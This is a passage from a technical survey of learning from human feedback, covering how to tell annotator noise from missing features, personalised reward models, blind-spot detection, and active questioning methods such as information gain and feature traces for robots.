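The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing. Two much larger reward models, with 27 billion and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. The distributional models did better, but even a score of 0.648 means that the model ranks a divisive pair above an uncontroversial one only about 65% of the time. Language models acting as judges barely distinguished the two kinds of pair, picking a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed.

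The shape of the disagreement is another reason to doubt that it is all noise. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators' scores often form clusters or opposite camps instead of varying slightly around one value. Groups with different tastes would produce that pattern, while small, independent errors around a shared opinion usually would not. A normal curve can only represent two camps as one wide spread, so the paper uses a reward model whose predicted distribution of scores can have several peaks. The model predicted several peaks more often for responses on which people disagreed more.

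### Features recovered from preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for the features that drive people's choices without deciding in advance what those features might be. Their method has four steps:

1. They convert each pair of responses into lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the text, and take the difference.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair.
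3. A language model describes each feature in words, and another checks the description on new pairs.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

They applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the 32 features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672. A reward model that read the full text scored 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Where annotators had explained their choices in writing, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33% for features chosen at random.

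These results partly support both views. Identifiable features drive many of the labels, but adding more text features increased redundancy and hardly improved the predictions. Even the reward model with access to the full text left much of the variation unexplained. The rest could be noise or could depend on the person, and the text of the responses cannot show which.

The features also had different effects in different datasets. On LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered that chance by 14 points. Jokes made a response more likely to win among Reddit users and less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets to train one model, and the source of each label then becomes hidden context.

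A recovered feature can also be misleading. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centre or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. The annotators probably disliked the irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when it is relevant.

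Community Alignment also records which annotator gave each answer, so the researchers could estimate how much a feature's effect varied between people. The most divisive feature was using paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Paragraphs lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 percentage points overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred them. A model that treated those annotators' choices as noise would always give them lists.

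Using this information improved predictions only slightly. The researchers took up to 16 conversations from each annotator and fitted a personal weight for paragraphs, which raised the score on new conversations by up to 1.1%. They adjusted only one feature, so personalising everything might help more. But the result suggests that even the clearest personal difference in the dataset accounts for little of the unpredictability.

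### Adapting to individual people

Fitting separate weights for every new person takes extra training. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* avoids some of this by inferring a hidden variable for each user and using it as an input to the reward model. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, instead give a few examples of a person's choices to a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which then predicts the person's next choice without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei assume that everyone's reward depends on the same known features but that people weight those features differently.

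They argue that binary choices alone are not enough for this. In their simplified network, the prediction depends on the person's choices only through one average, taken over each choice (+1 or −1) multiplied by the difference in features between the two options. This average is a non-linear function of the person's weights, but the network can apply only one fixed linear transformation to it. A transformation that works for the people in the training data will therefore give wrong predictions for some other people, even with unlimited examples.

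Sun and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit of binary choices, but their proof applies only to a network with a single linear layer of attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine its examples. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks an option 95% of the time has a stronger preference than someone who picks it 73% of the time, so a suitable non-linear method could recover the weights exactly from enough varied choices.

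Their remedy is to record how long the person takes to choose. They use a standard model from psychology, called drift-diffusion, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. Strong preferences then lead to faster choices, and

difference in reward = average choice / (2 · average response time)

For example, when the reward difference is 1, the person chooses the better option 73% of the time, with an average response time of 0.23 in the model's units. When the difference is 3, the person chooses it 95% of the time, with an average response time of 0.15. The ratio is exactly proportional to the person's weights, so the simple network can use it.

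Sun and colleagues tested this with simulated people and with data from 42 participants who chose between pairs of snacks. The table gives the results for GPT-2, an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters. For the snack data, the network's input included 16 of the participant's earlier choices.

| Person making the choices | Accuracy with choices only | Accuracy with response times too |
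|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar to those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, unlike those in training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Real, from the training group | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Real, from a new group | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped most with unfamiliar people. The gain in the simulation was large partly because the simulated response times came from the same drift-diffusion model as the theory. The smaller gain on real choices is better evidence, but choosing between snacks is much simpler than comparing two pages of text. With written responses, people would spend much of the time reading, so a slow choice might only mean that the responses were long. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

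### When the missing feature describes the operator

A robot's planner can use the same kind of information about its supervisor. For example, the contextual competence-aware system of Mahmud and colleagues distinguishes experts from apprentices. It also learns how an operator's condition tends to change, so it can plan to reach a difficult spot when the right person is likely to be free.

In one simulation, a drone photographed four sites with help from an operator who might be available, partly available or busy. The original competence-aware system averaged over these conditions and became level-optimal in only 78% of cases, whereas the contextual system reached 100%. In a separate comparison, both systems had perfect knowledge of their competence. The contextual system earned an average total reward of 188, against 116 for the original, and its average demand on the operator was 24 instead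 of 144.

The other simulation had a delivery vehicle with two remote operators. The first was local and could be busy with another vehicle, while the second was always available but sometimes had a poor connection. The second operator checked the vehicle's decisions with a consistency of 0.8 when the connection was good and 0.7 when it was poor, and helped to drive in some conditions, but only with a good connection. Knowing the state of the connection therefore made this operator's approvals only slightly more predictable, but the planner could also use it to determine what help was available.

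When the time of day and weather stayed the same, both systems became level-optimal for all the actions they took, although the original system learned more slowly. When these conditions varied, the original system's level-optimality fluctuated and sometimes fell to 70%. It also asked the operators for help about twice as often as the contextual system.

However, features of the person also multiply the number of states. The delivery simulation has two operators with two possible conditions each, so recording their conditions and which one is in charge gives eight combinations, before counting demand, time of day and weather. A real supervisor's tiredness or mood may also be hard to measure.

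The robot also has an easier decision than many chatbots because only one operator is in charge at a time. Once it identifies the operator, it can follow that person's rule. A company that trains one chatbot for everyone cannot satisfy both the people who want a refusal and those who want an answer to the same request, even if it can predict perfectly who wants which. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change would benefit one group without making another worse off. There can be many such policies, and choosing between them requires deciding how much each group's preferences should count.

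## Whether noise can be told apart from a missing feature

The feedback counts for a single state cannot show whether a designer should look for a missing feature or accept that the person makes mistakes. Suppose a binary feature that the robot doesn't record has its usual value 95% of the time, and the correct answer reverses whenever it doesn't. A person with a consistency of 0.95 then gives the usual signal with a probability of

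0.95 · 0.95 + 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.905

A person with a consistency of 0.905 and no missing feature gives that signal just as often. If the feature varies independently from one request to the next, the order of the answers also follows the same pattern for both people. More answers only give the robot a more precise estimate of the 90.5% rate.

Many other combinations fit equally well. For any consistency c from 0.905 to 1, a feature that has its usual value in a share w of cases produces the same rate if

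w = (c − 0.095) / (2c − 1)

At one extreme, the person errs 9.5% of the time and no feature is missing. At the other, the person never errs and the missing feature has its unusual value 9.5% of the time.

The robot's estimate of its own epistemic uncertainty doesn't help either, because what counts as epistemic depends on the features it has. Once a robot that records only "closed" has learned the rate of 90.5%, it has no epistemic uncertainty left, even if every refusal was for a heavy door. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the kind of uncertainty may not matter to a learner that has to decide immediately. It matters when the learner can refuse, wait or collect more information, as most robots in this field can.

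### Comparing the records with an assumed consistency

A robot can better tell noise apart from a missing feature if its designer assumes a minimum value for c, the person's consistency. The 2022 algorithm of Basich and colleagues uses such a minimum before it flags a state as indiscriminate. For each possible signal, it calculates how probable the records would be if that signal were correct and the person gave it with the assumed consistency, then keeps the highest probability.

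With two signals, the probability of exactly k correct answers out of n is

n! / (k! · (n − k)!) · c^k · (1 − c)^(n − k)

The table shows some results for 30 responses, with c at 0.9 and approval as the correct signal.

| Approvals–refusals | Probability of exactly this split | Probability of at least this many refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 27–3 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 26–4 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 22–8 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
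| 15–15 | 3 in 100 million | 4 in 100 million |

An even split almost certainly means that the person isn't 90% consistent or that the state leaves out something they consider. A 26–4 split is unremarkable. The 22–8 split looks suspicious only if the person is assumed to be 90% consistent. A person with a consistency of 0.75 and no missing feature has a 16% chance of producing exactly that record. In the opening example, the usual signal makes up 90.5% of the feedback, so a robot that assumes a consistency of at least 0.9 would have no reason to suspect a missing feature, however long it waited.

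The designer therefore needs another way to get c, such as measuring it in states where the robot is known to have every relevant feature. This works only if the person is equally reliable in every state, and people probably make more mistakes about some doors than others.

The middle column of the table is also a poor basis for a test, because more responses mean more possible splits, and each one becomes less probable. With 3,000 responses, even the most likely split, 2,700–300, has a probability of only 0.024. If the designer set a threshold of 0.05, the robot would treat this record as too improbable, although the person behaved exactly as assumed. This starts to happen at about 700 responses. The right-hand column avoids the problem by adding up the probabilities of all splits at least as bad as the observed one. For a typical record from a person with the assumed consistency, this sum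 stays near one half, however many responses there are.

Basich and colleagues don't specify this tail test. They describe the quantity as the probability of having observed all the labelled instances, which could mean the probability of one particular sequence. That would be even worse, because any given sequence of 27 approvals and 3 refusals has a probability of about 6 in 100,000.

The paper's text and pseudocode also contradict each other. In the pseudocode, the robot flags a state if the probability is below the threshold, but according to the text, it considers only states where the probability is at least the threshold. It would then ignore the 15–15 split and keep the 26–4 one. The pseudocode must be right, because the step is meant to avoid flagging states by chance.

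Even a tail test will raise some false alarms if the robot uses it often enough. With 1,000 combinations of state and action, 30 responses for each, and a threshold of 1%, the robot would flag about eight combinations even if c were exactly 0.9 and no feature were missing.

### Asking about the same door again

The robot doesn't have to assume a value for c if it can ask about the same door twice. The door's weight stays the same, but the person's slips should be independent. In the opening example, the person with a consistency of 0.95 gives matching answers about the same door 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), and the person with a consistency of 0.905 does so 82.8% of the time. Both give matching answers 82.8% of the time about two different doors that look alike to the robot. More agreement about the same door than about two doors that look alike is therefore a sign that the answers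 depend on something the robot doesn't record.

A second supervisor makes it possible to detect disagreement as well. In each row of the following table, half of all responses at closed doors are approvals. The figures assume that half the doors are heavy, that c is 0.95 wherever people follow a rule, and that nobody remembers an earlier answer.

| Cause of the even split | Same person, same door | Same person, two doors | Two supervisors, same door |
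|---|---|---|---|
| Both supervisors answer at random | 50% agree | 50% agree | 50% agree |
| Both refuse heavy doors, and the robot doesn't record weight | 90.5% | 50% | 90.5% |
| One approves every door, the other refuses every door | 90.5% | 90.5% | 9.5% |

The three causes are easy to tell apart here. The robot can ask one person twice about each of 11 doors and conclude that the answers aren't random if at least nine pairs match. Someone answering at random would pass this test 3% of the time, and someone with a rule about weight would pass it 92% of the time. The rare feature in the opening example is much harder to detect, because telling a match rate of 90.5% from one of 82.8% with similar reliability takes about 170 doors.

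However, people remember their answers and may repeat a mistake to seem consistent, which would make noise look like a missing feature. A missing feature can also look like noise if it changes between the two requests. For example, a driver who took over because of a queue behind the car might not do so a minute later, when the queue has gone. The robot must also repeat the situation itself, not just its description of it, since "a closed door" could be a different door the second time.

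Comparing people requires them to have judged the same cases, which is difficult when there are many people. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) points out that a method that simply uses one expert's answer to predict another's needs every pair of experts to have judged a sizeable number of the same cases. The paper instead sorts experts into groups whose members tend to answer alike. Its real data consist of 20,426 judgements of 1,560 images, or about 13 per image.

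### Predicting the second answer from the first

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn the comparison of repeated answers into a general method. They train a model on cases with two independent answers each. The model predicts the first answer from the case alone, and the second from the case and the first answer. They compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answers. A student who already knows everything there is to know gains nothing by peeking, so a model that predicts better after seeing the first answer must be missing something.

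One example is a model that predicts a 50% chance of heads. The model may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell which of two coins with opposite biases is being tossed. If the coin is fair, the result of one toss doesn't change the prediction for the next, but if the coin is biased in an unknown direction, one head makes a second more likely.

For a given answer y, they calculate

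V = P(y) · (P(second answer is y, given that the first is y) − P(y))

When half the closed doors are light and half are heavy, the probability of approval is 0.5. After one approval, the probability of a second for the same door rises to 0.905, so V is 0.5 × (0.905 − 0.5), or 0.2025. The square root of V is 0.45, which is the difference between the robot's prediction of 50% and each of the true rates, 95% and 5%. V is zero for a supervisor who answers at random.

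Johnson and colleagues prove that this works generally. If the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated, meaning that they match the observed frequencies, then V equals the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the true probability for each case. V therefore limits how many large errors there can be. If V is 0.0005, for instance, at most 5% of doors can have a true approval rate 10 or more percentage points from the predicted one. The proof requires no assumption about c. They also cite an earlier result that data with only one answer per case cannot generally reveal this gap without assumptions about how people answer.

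The researchers tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The model had to predict what share of people would choose each label. In a harder version, they added more classes and scrambled the centre of each image, so the model had less information than the people who had labelled it. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with its actual squared error, both summed over the possible labels.

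| Method | Original images: estimated | Actual | Harder version: estimated | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pair-predicting model | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from how much the predictions of separately trained networks differ. Its error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its uncertainty estimate didn't change because all eight networks lacked the same information and so made similar predictions. A robot that relied on an ensemble to detect missing features could fail in the same way.

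In another test, the hidden feature was an unsafe patch on a frozen lake in a grid world. Experts took shortcuts across the ice but avoided the patch, which was in a different place each time. The model learned from pairs of expert routes but could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, simply imitating the experts would have meant crossing the lake at random. The researchers instead rejected any route that became much more probable after the model had seen an expert take it. In the examples they show, this left only routes around the lake when the patch was hidden, while the model still crossed the lake when it could see the patch. They call the experiment a proof of concept and illustrate it with example routes, so it doesn't establish how often the method would fail.

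A high V doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is missing from the state. A model that has door size but hasn't learned to use it would also gain from seeing the first answer. The calibration condition can also fail. In a test with generated sentences, some of the model's confidence scores were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model.

The result also depends on who gives the two answers. The MultiPref dataset already has the right format, with four annotators for each pair of chatbot responses, but because its answers come from different annotators, the method would count differences in taste as noise. It would count them as missing information if the same annotator gave both answers.

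### Testing candidate features on new records

Repeated answers can show that a feature is missing but not which one. To find out, the robot has to try candidate features, as in the refinement algorithm, and check whether they predict feedback it did not train on.

The check is fairly powerful even with few records. Suppose the robot requires a new feature to predict at least 13 of 15 held-out answers. When the closed doors are evenly mixed, door size passes 96% of the time, and an irrelevant feature passes about 0.4% of the time. But if the robot tries 50 irrelevant features and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 17%. Requiring 26 of 30 held-out answers lowers that chance to about 0.15%, while door size still passes 98% of the time.

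This test is much better at showing that a feature is missing than at showing that the feedback is noise. If adding a feature improves the predictions for new records, some of the variation was not noise, although the feature may only be a proxy for the real one. If no candidate feature improves them, the person may be inconsistent, but it is also possible that the sensors don't detect the right feature, that two features matter only in combination, or that there is too little data to fit a model with the extra feature.

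Reinforcement-learning researchers used similar tests long before this work on human feedback. In 1991, Chapman and Kaelbling described an agent that starts by treating all situations as the same state and splits a state when a statistical test shows that one of the agent's inputs affects the expected reward. McCallum's methods from the mid-1990s could also split a state according to what the agent observed earlier. These agents compared rewards from the environment instead of a person's answers. Chapman and Kaelbling's method also tests inputs one at a time, so it has the same difficulty with features that matter only in combination.

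An agent that later learns the outcomes can detect missing information without any candidate features. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) applies this idea to doctors' decisions about whether to hospitalise patients. It pairs patients whose recorded features are identical and swaps the doctors' decisions about them. If the decisions differed only at random, swaps would improve the match between decisions and outcomes as often as they worsened it. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps worsened the match and two improved it, so the doctors seem to have known something that the recorded features left out.

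This is some of the clearest evidence that variation in real people's decisions within one recorded state can carry information. The campus robot could run the same test if it knew which doors had caused damage. But the test would miss features that affect only what a person wants. For example, a driver who takes over because of a queue behind the car isn't predicting a worse outcome for the manoeuvre, so swapping that driver's decisions might make no difference.

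### Blind spots from an incomplete state

An agent may not need to identify the missing feature if it can learn where its description of the world is unreliable. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that train in a simulator and then act in the real world. In the paper's example, the simulator for a self-driving car contains no emergency vehicles. The car cannot tell a road with an ambulance from one without, so it keeps driving when it should pull over.

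A *blind spot* is a state in which the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to the agent. One reliable report of an unacceptable action therefore proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of reports of acceptable actions proves that it isn't one. If the action is unacceptable in 1% of the situations, 100 reports from randomly chosen situations will all miss the problem 37% of the time.

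People's reports are not perfectly reliable. Suppose a supervisor wrongly calls an acceptable action unacceptable 5% of the time. After 30 reports about a safe state, there is a 79% chance that at least one is a false alarm. Treating any report of an unacceptable action as proof of a blind spot would therefore mislabel most well-tested safe states.

The researchers' own false alarms come mainly from demonstrations. When an expert does something different from what the agent would have done, the agent records a possible error, although both actions may be fine. To deal with this, they use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a standard method for combining unreliable labels:

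1. The algorithm starts with a guess about each state, based on the average of its labels.
2. It uses the guesses to estimate how common blind spots are, and how often safe states and blind spots each receive an "unacceptable" label.
3. It uses those rates to improve its guess about each state.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing.

As an invented example, suppose the algorithm estimates that 10% of states are blind spots, and that blind spots receive an "unacceptable" label 20% of the time and safe states 1% of the time. A state with two such labels out of ten has an 89% probability of being a blind spot, although a majority vote would label it safe. If the feedback cannot contain false alarms, the researchers fix the rate of "unacceptable" labels for safe states at zero.

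A classifier then learns from these results to predict blind spots among states the agent hasn't visited. This works only if blind spots are associated with features the agent does have. For example, the car may not recognise an ambulance, but it may still detect a large vehicle of an unusual colour.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two simple games. In Catcher, the agent learned to catch falling fruit but later met bad fruit, which it couldn't tell from the good kind. In FlappyBird, it learned to fly a bird high before swooping between pipes. It later met copper pipes, near which flying high was dangerous, but it couldn't detect what the pipes were made of. All the feedback came from a program that knew the missing feature. For the results below, this program was lenient and objected only to serious mistakes. The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and missed blind spots,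 and a perfect score is 1.

| Feedback | F1 score on unvisited states, Catcher | Reward, FlappyBird | How often the agent asked for help, FlappyBird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of randomly chosen states | 0.70 | – | – |
| Corrections while the agent acts | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations, with every difference recorded as an error | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, with each difference then reviewed | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
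| None, agent never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, agent always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

Where feedback comes from can matter more than how noisy it is. With corrections, the agent avoided more than half of the loss while asking for help only 14% of the time. Reviewed demonstrations gave the worst results, even though their labels were more accurate than those of unreviewed ones. In Catcher, the expert stayed away from bad fruit, so the demonstrations didn't show the mistakes the agent made near it. Once the review had marked the agent's actions at a safe distance as acceptable, the agent had no reason to ask for help as it moved closer.

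The Dawid–Skene method usually beat majority voting and a version that used every label separately, but it only equalled majority voting with demonstrations from the lenient expert in Catcher. The hidden differences in the experiments were in regions that the visible features could partly identify, such as the right-hand side of the screen in Catcher, so the results don't show whether the classifier can predict blind spots that have little connection to anything the agent can see.

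### Mistakes and preferences

Even an agent that predicts a person's answers perfectly has to decide which ones are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to identify them. They describe a person as a combination of a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

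Suppose the campus supervisor approves 95% of light doors and 5% of heavy ones. The supervisor might want only light doors opened and be right 95% of the time, or want only heavy doors opened and be right 5% of the time. Both explanations predict the same answers to every question, including repeated ones, so none of the tests above can separate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an agent can't rule out the second explanation, absurd as it may seem, by preferring simpler ones. Given a reasonable explanation of someone's behaviour, the agent can reverse the reward and have the planner do the opposite of what the reward calls for, which adds almost no complexity. Some degenerate explanations are even simpler, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. The argument assumes a "reasonable" measure of complexity, and they acknowledge that its conclusion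 is false for some artificial measures. They conclude that the agent needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they reason that can't be learned from observation alone.

The requirement that c be well above one half is an assumption of this kind, but a mild one that people routinely make about each other. Even without it, repeated answers can settle the narrower question of whether a missing feature would make feedback more predictable.

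Even after the agent finds a feature that predicts the feedback, it still has to tell whether the pattern reflects a good reason or an error. Suppose a supervisor refuses more doors late in the afternoon. Adding the time of day makes the feedback more predictable, so the search would accept it. The supervisor may have a good reason, such as a lack of staff to help a stuck robot, or may simply be tired. The robot should follow the pattern in the first case and probably discount the late refusals in the second, but the record of approvals and refusals is the same in both.

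### False alarms

Inconsistent people are the main cause of false alarms, and the risk depends on how far the designer has overestimated their consistency, c. If c is really 0.75 but the designer assumes 0.9, a robot with enough records will flag nearly every state it tests, including those with no missing features. Alarms in almost every state therefore mean that the assumed consistency is probably wrong, while alarms in only a few related states, such as those with closed doors, are more likely to mean that a feature is missing.

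Some people are inconsistent only at first. Basich and colleagues (2022) point out that a new supervisor may not know what the system can do, and suggest a training phase and standard criteria for giving feedback. They simulated a supervisor whose consistency started at 0.6 and rose by 0.1 after each trip. The car reached level-optimality about as quickly as with a fixed consistency of 0.9 or 1, while a fixed consistency of 0.8 required roughly twice as many signals. This experiment didn't include the search for missing features, which would have been more vulnerable to the early mistakes. If a slower learner gave 20 correct answers out of 30 in some state, a test that assumed a consistency of 0.9 would put the probability of a record that poor at about 1 in 2,000. Discarding the oldest records would reduce the problem, but the robot would then take longer to collect enough.

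A borderline decision can also look like a missing feature, since under the Boltzmann model even a careful person's answers would be close to random, and no extra feature would make them predictable. Asking again about the same door would help tell the two apart, because the person's two answers would agree little more often than chance if the decision were borderline. Mistakenly searching for a feature would probably do little harm anyway, because the person doesn't much mind which way the decision goes.

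### Missing features that leave feedback predictable

A missing feature may not raise an alarm, and the most predictable feedback can be the most misleading. Suppose the consistency c is 0.9 and only one closed door in 20 is heavy. The robot records 86% approval instead of 90%, and a tail test with a 1% threshold would need roughly 800 responses in that state to detect this gap 90% of the time. Repeated questions can reveal such a feature without an assumed value of c, but only if the robot asks about enough doors to include some heavy ones.

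A missing feature can't be detected from data in which it never varies. In the fixed-route experiment, for example, visibility at the single crosswalk was always the same. The robot could ask a hundred people about that crosswalk, or one person a hundred times, without learning how visibility affects their answers. V would be zero because the robot's prediction for that crosswalk would be correct.

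A missing feature can also go undetected because it coincides with an active one, as when a building's owner paints all the light push doors green, and no others. If the robot already uses colour, it has no indiscriminate state, so it never starts a search. Even if it did, adding size and opening mechanism wouldn't improve its predictions on held-out records from the same building.

More records from that building would not show which rule is right, because the two rules agree on all of its doors. The robot needs to see a door on which the rules disagree, or hear from the supervisor that colour is not the reason.

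## Asking the person for the missing information

The robot should choose its questions based on its best estimate of what has gone wrong. To find out whether its supervisor judges by size or colour, it can ask about a heavy green door. If the answers are noise, more questions mostly waste the person's time. If the person taught a known feature badly, the robot needs comparisons in which that feature differs. If the robot lacks the feature, the person has to convey what the feature is, and choosing between two of the robot's movements is a poor way to do that.

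### Questions that separate the robot's hypotheses

If a robot asks the question whose answer it finds hardest to predict, the person may not be able to answer reliably. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Asking Easy Questions*. A household robot is learning how fast to reach for plates, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to suit the person. The least predictable comparison is between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, because half of the possible preferences fall on each side, but the person can't tell those speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal, a popular method at the time, would rate a question with two identical options as the best possible one.

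They propose choosing the question with the highest expected *information gain*:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer | hypothesis)

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the robot knew what the person wanted, averaged over its hypotheses about what the person wants. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes this criterion as a search for the cases on which the hypotheses disagree most.

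Suppose the campus robot thinks there is a 70% chance that its supervisor decides by size and a 30% chance that they decide by colour. It also knows that the supervisor approves about half of its requests at glass doors, which neither rule explains.

| | Glass door | Heavy green door |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval if the rule is size | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of approval if the rule is colour | 50% | 95% |
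| Overall chance of approval | 50% | 32% |
| Uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 0.90 bits |
| Average uncertainty if the robot knew the rule | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.62 bits |

A robot that picks the question with the least predictable answer would ask about the glass door and learn nothing about the rule. If it picked the question with the most information gain, it would ask about the heavy green door instead.

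Bıyık and colleagues also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. They subtract a penalty from the value of each question, and the robot stops when no question's value exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot asks about the heavy green door. If the supervisor refuses, the robot becomes 98% sure that the rule is size, and it stops because another such question would gain it only 0.08 bits. If the supervisor approves, another question would gain it 0.32 bits, so the robot asks again.

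Their proof that this stopping rule is optimal covers only questions the robot fixes in advance. The rule can fail if the robot chooses each question based on earlier answers. Suppose the person cares about only one of two features and answers at random about the other. The robot doesn't know which feature matters or whether the person wants more or less of it. Asking which feature matters gains 1 bit of information, and a comparison on either feature gains half a bit. If these questions cost 1.2 and 0.6 bits, neither seems worth asking. But once the person names the feature, a comparison on it gains a full bit, so the two questions together gain 2 bits at a cost of 1.8.

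In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 about one task on a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

### Why information gain overlooks a missing feature

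The glass doors have an information gain of zero even if the supervisor follows a strict rule about something the robot doesn't record, such as whether there is a meeting behind the glass. The robot can't distinguish that rule from noise using its hypotheses, so a criterion that keeps it from asking about noise also keeps it from asking about the missing feature.

*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) proves a general version of this. An agent can choose between two experiments. The first helps it estimate a quantity in its theory, and the theory describes that experiment correctly. The second would expose a mechanism that the theory leaves out, but according to the theory, its result is unrelated to that quantity. The agent therefore always chooses the first experiment and grows more confident in its estimate without ever testing whether the theory is adequate.

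The same happens to a robot that considers only colour. It expects approval at a heavy green door and sees nothing to learn from asking. If it adds "the supervisor goes by size" as a hypothesis and gives the two rules even odds, the expected information from asking rises to 0.71 bits. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* proposes this kind of remedy, in which the agent first suggests a change to its theory, then picks the experiment that best distinguishes the changed theory from every version of the current one.

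A wrong model can also lead expected information gain to favour questions that turn out to be less informative than predicted, as *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) points out. The paper treats the choice of question as a game against an opponent who may alter the true process within set limits, and looks for the questions that do best in the worst case. This makes the robot more cautious about its model but doesn't identify which feature to add. Candidate features still have to come from unused sensor readings, the person, or some other source.

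### Teaching the robot a new feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), Bobu and colleagues have the person teach the missing feature directly. The method works as follows:

1. The person corrects the robot, and the robot estimates β, its confidence that its features can explain the correction.
2. If β is below a threshold, the robot asks for several *feature traces*.
3. It trains a small neural network on the traces to calculate the new feature from its raw measurements, such as the positions of its joints and of nearby objects.
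4. It adds the feature to its reward with a weight of zero, then goes back to the original correction and uses it to update the weights.
5. It plans a new path.

A feature trace is a movement from a state where the feature's value is high to one where it is low. If the feature is closeness to a laptop, the person puts the robot's hand above the laptop and moves the hand away until the distance seems comfortable. The robot learns more from traces in different directions and from different heights than from repeats of the same movement.

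The training assumes that the feature falls along each trace, and that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. It applies these assumptions by comparing pairs of states. The probability that one state has the higher value follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the network's value for the feature in place of the reward. For two states from one trace, training pushes this probability towards 1 for the earlier state. For two starting points or two end points, it pushes the probability towards one half. Without this second kind of pair, the network could give each trace its own scale. Using probabilities also lets the robot tolerate a trace that wobbles back towards the laptop.

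A few traces produce many comparisons. In one experiment, traces averaged 39 states. Ten traces of that length give 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 pairs with equal values. However, the pairs overlap so much that they contain far less information than 7,500 separate answers would.

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to infer the whole reward from demonstrations of the task. A good demonstration avoids the laptop, so it includes no examples of the bad states above the laptop. It also reflects every feature at once, so the network has to infer both what matters and how much. Feature traces let the robot learn what matters separately from how much it matters, and they deliberately include bad states.

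The comparison used three tasks, each missing one feature: distance from the laptop, height above the table, or a preference about how close the arm comes to a person. An expert supplied the traces and the longer demonstrations, which averaged 61 states. Both methods had access to the known features. FERL's reward was closer to the true one for every amount of data tested (p < 0.0001) and generally improved with more traces, while the other method showed no such trend. When the researchers planned paths between 100 pairs of start and end points, FERL's paths also scored better on the true reward (p = 0.0001).

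Twelve people then taught the same three features with ten traces each, using a mouse to drag a simulated arm because of the pandemic. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones. The difference from the expert's was not significant (p = 0.0964), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Rewards built on their features still beat those that deep inverse reinforcement learning inferred from the expert's demonstrations on the physical arm. FERL also had some expert help here, since an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights.

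These results show that people can teach a feature once they know what it is. The participants, all with technical backgrounds, had seen a description and picture of each feature beforehand. In real use, a person would have to recognise which feature prompted their correction. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature such as "comfort" might be too abstract to demonstrate.

The researchers also helped the robot by training the network on either positions or orientations, because it picked up accidental correlations between them when it received both. A robot that didn't yet know what the missing feature was might not know which measurements to leave out.

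The trigger can also fire by mistake. The earlier experiments with β showed that a clumsy push about a known feature can look unexplained. The robot would then ask for ten traces of a feature it already has.

### Features whose importance depends on context

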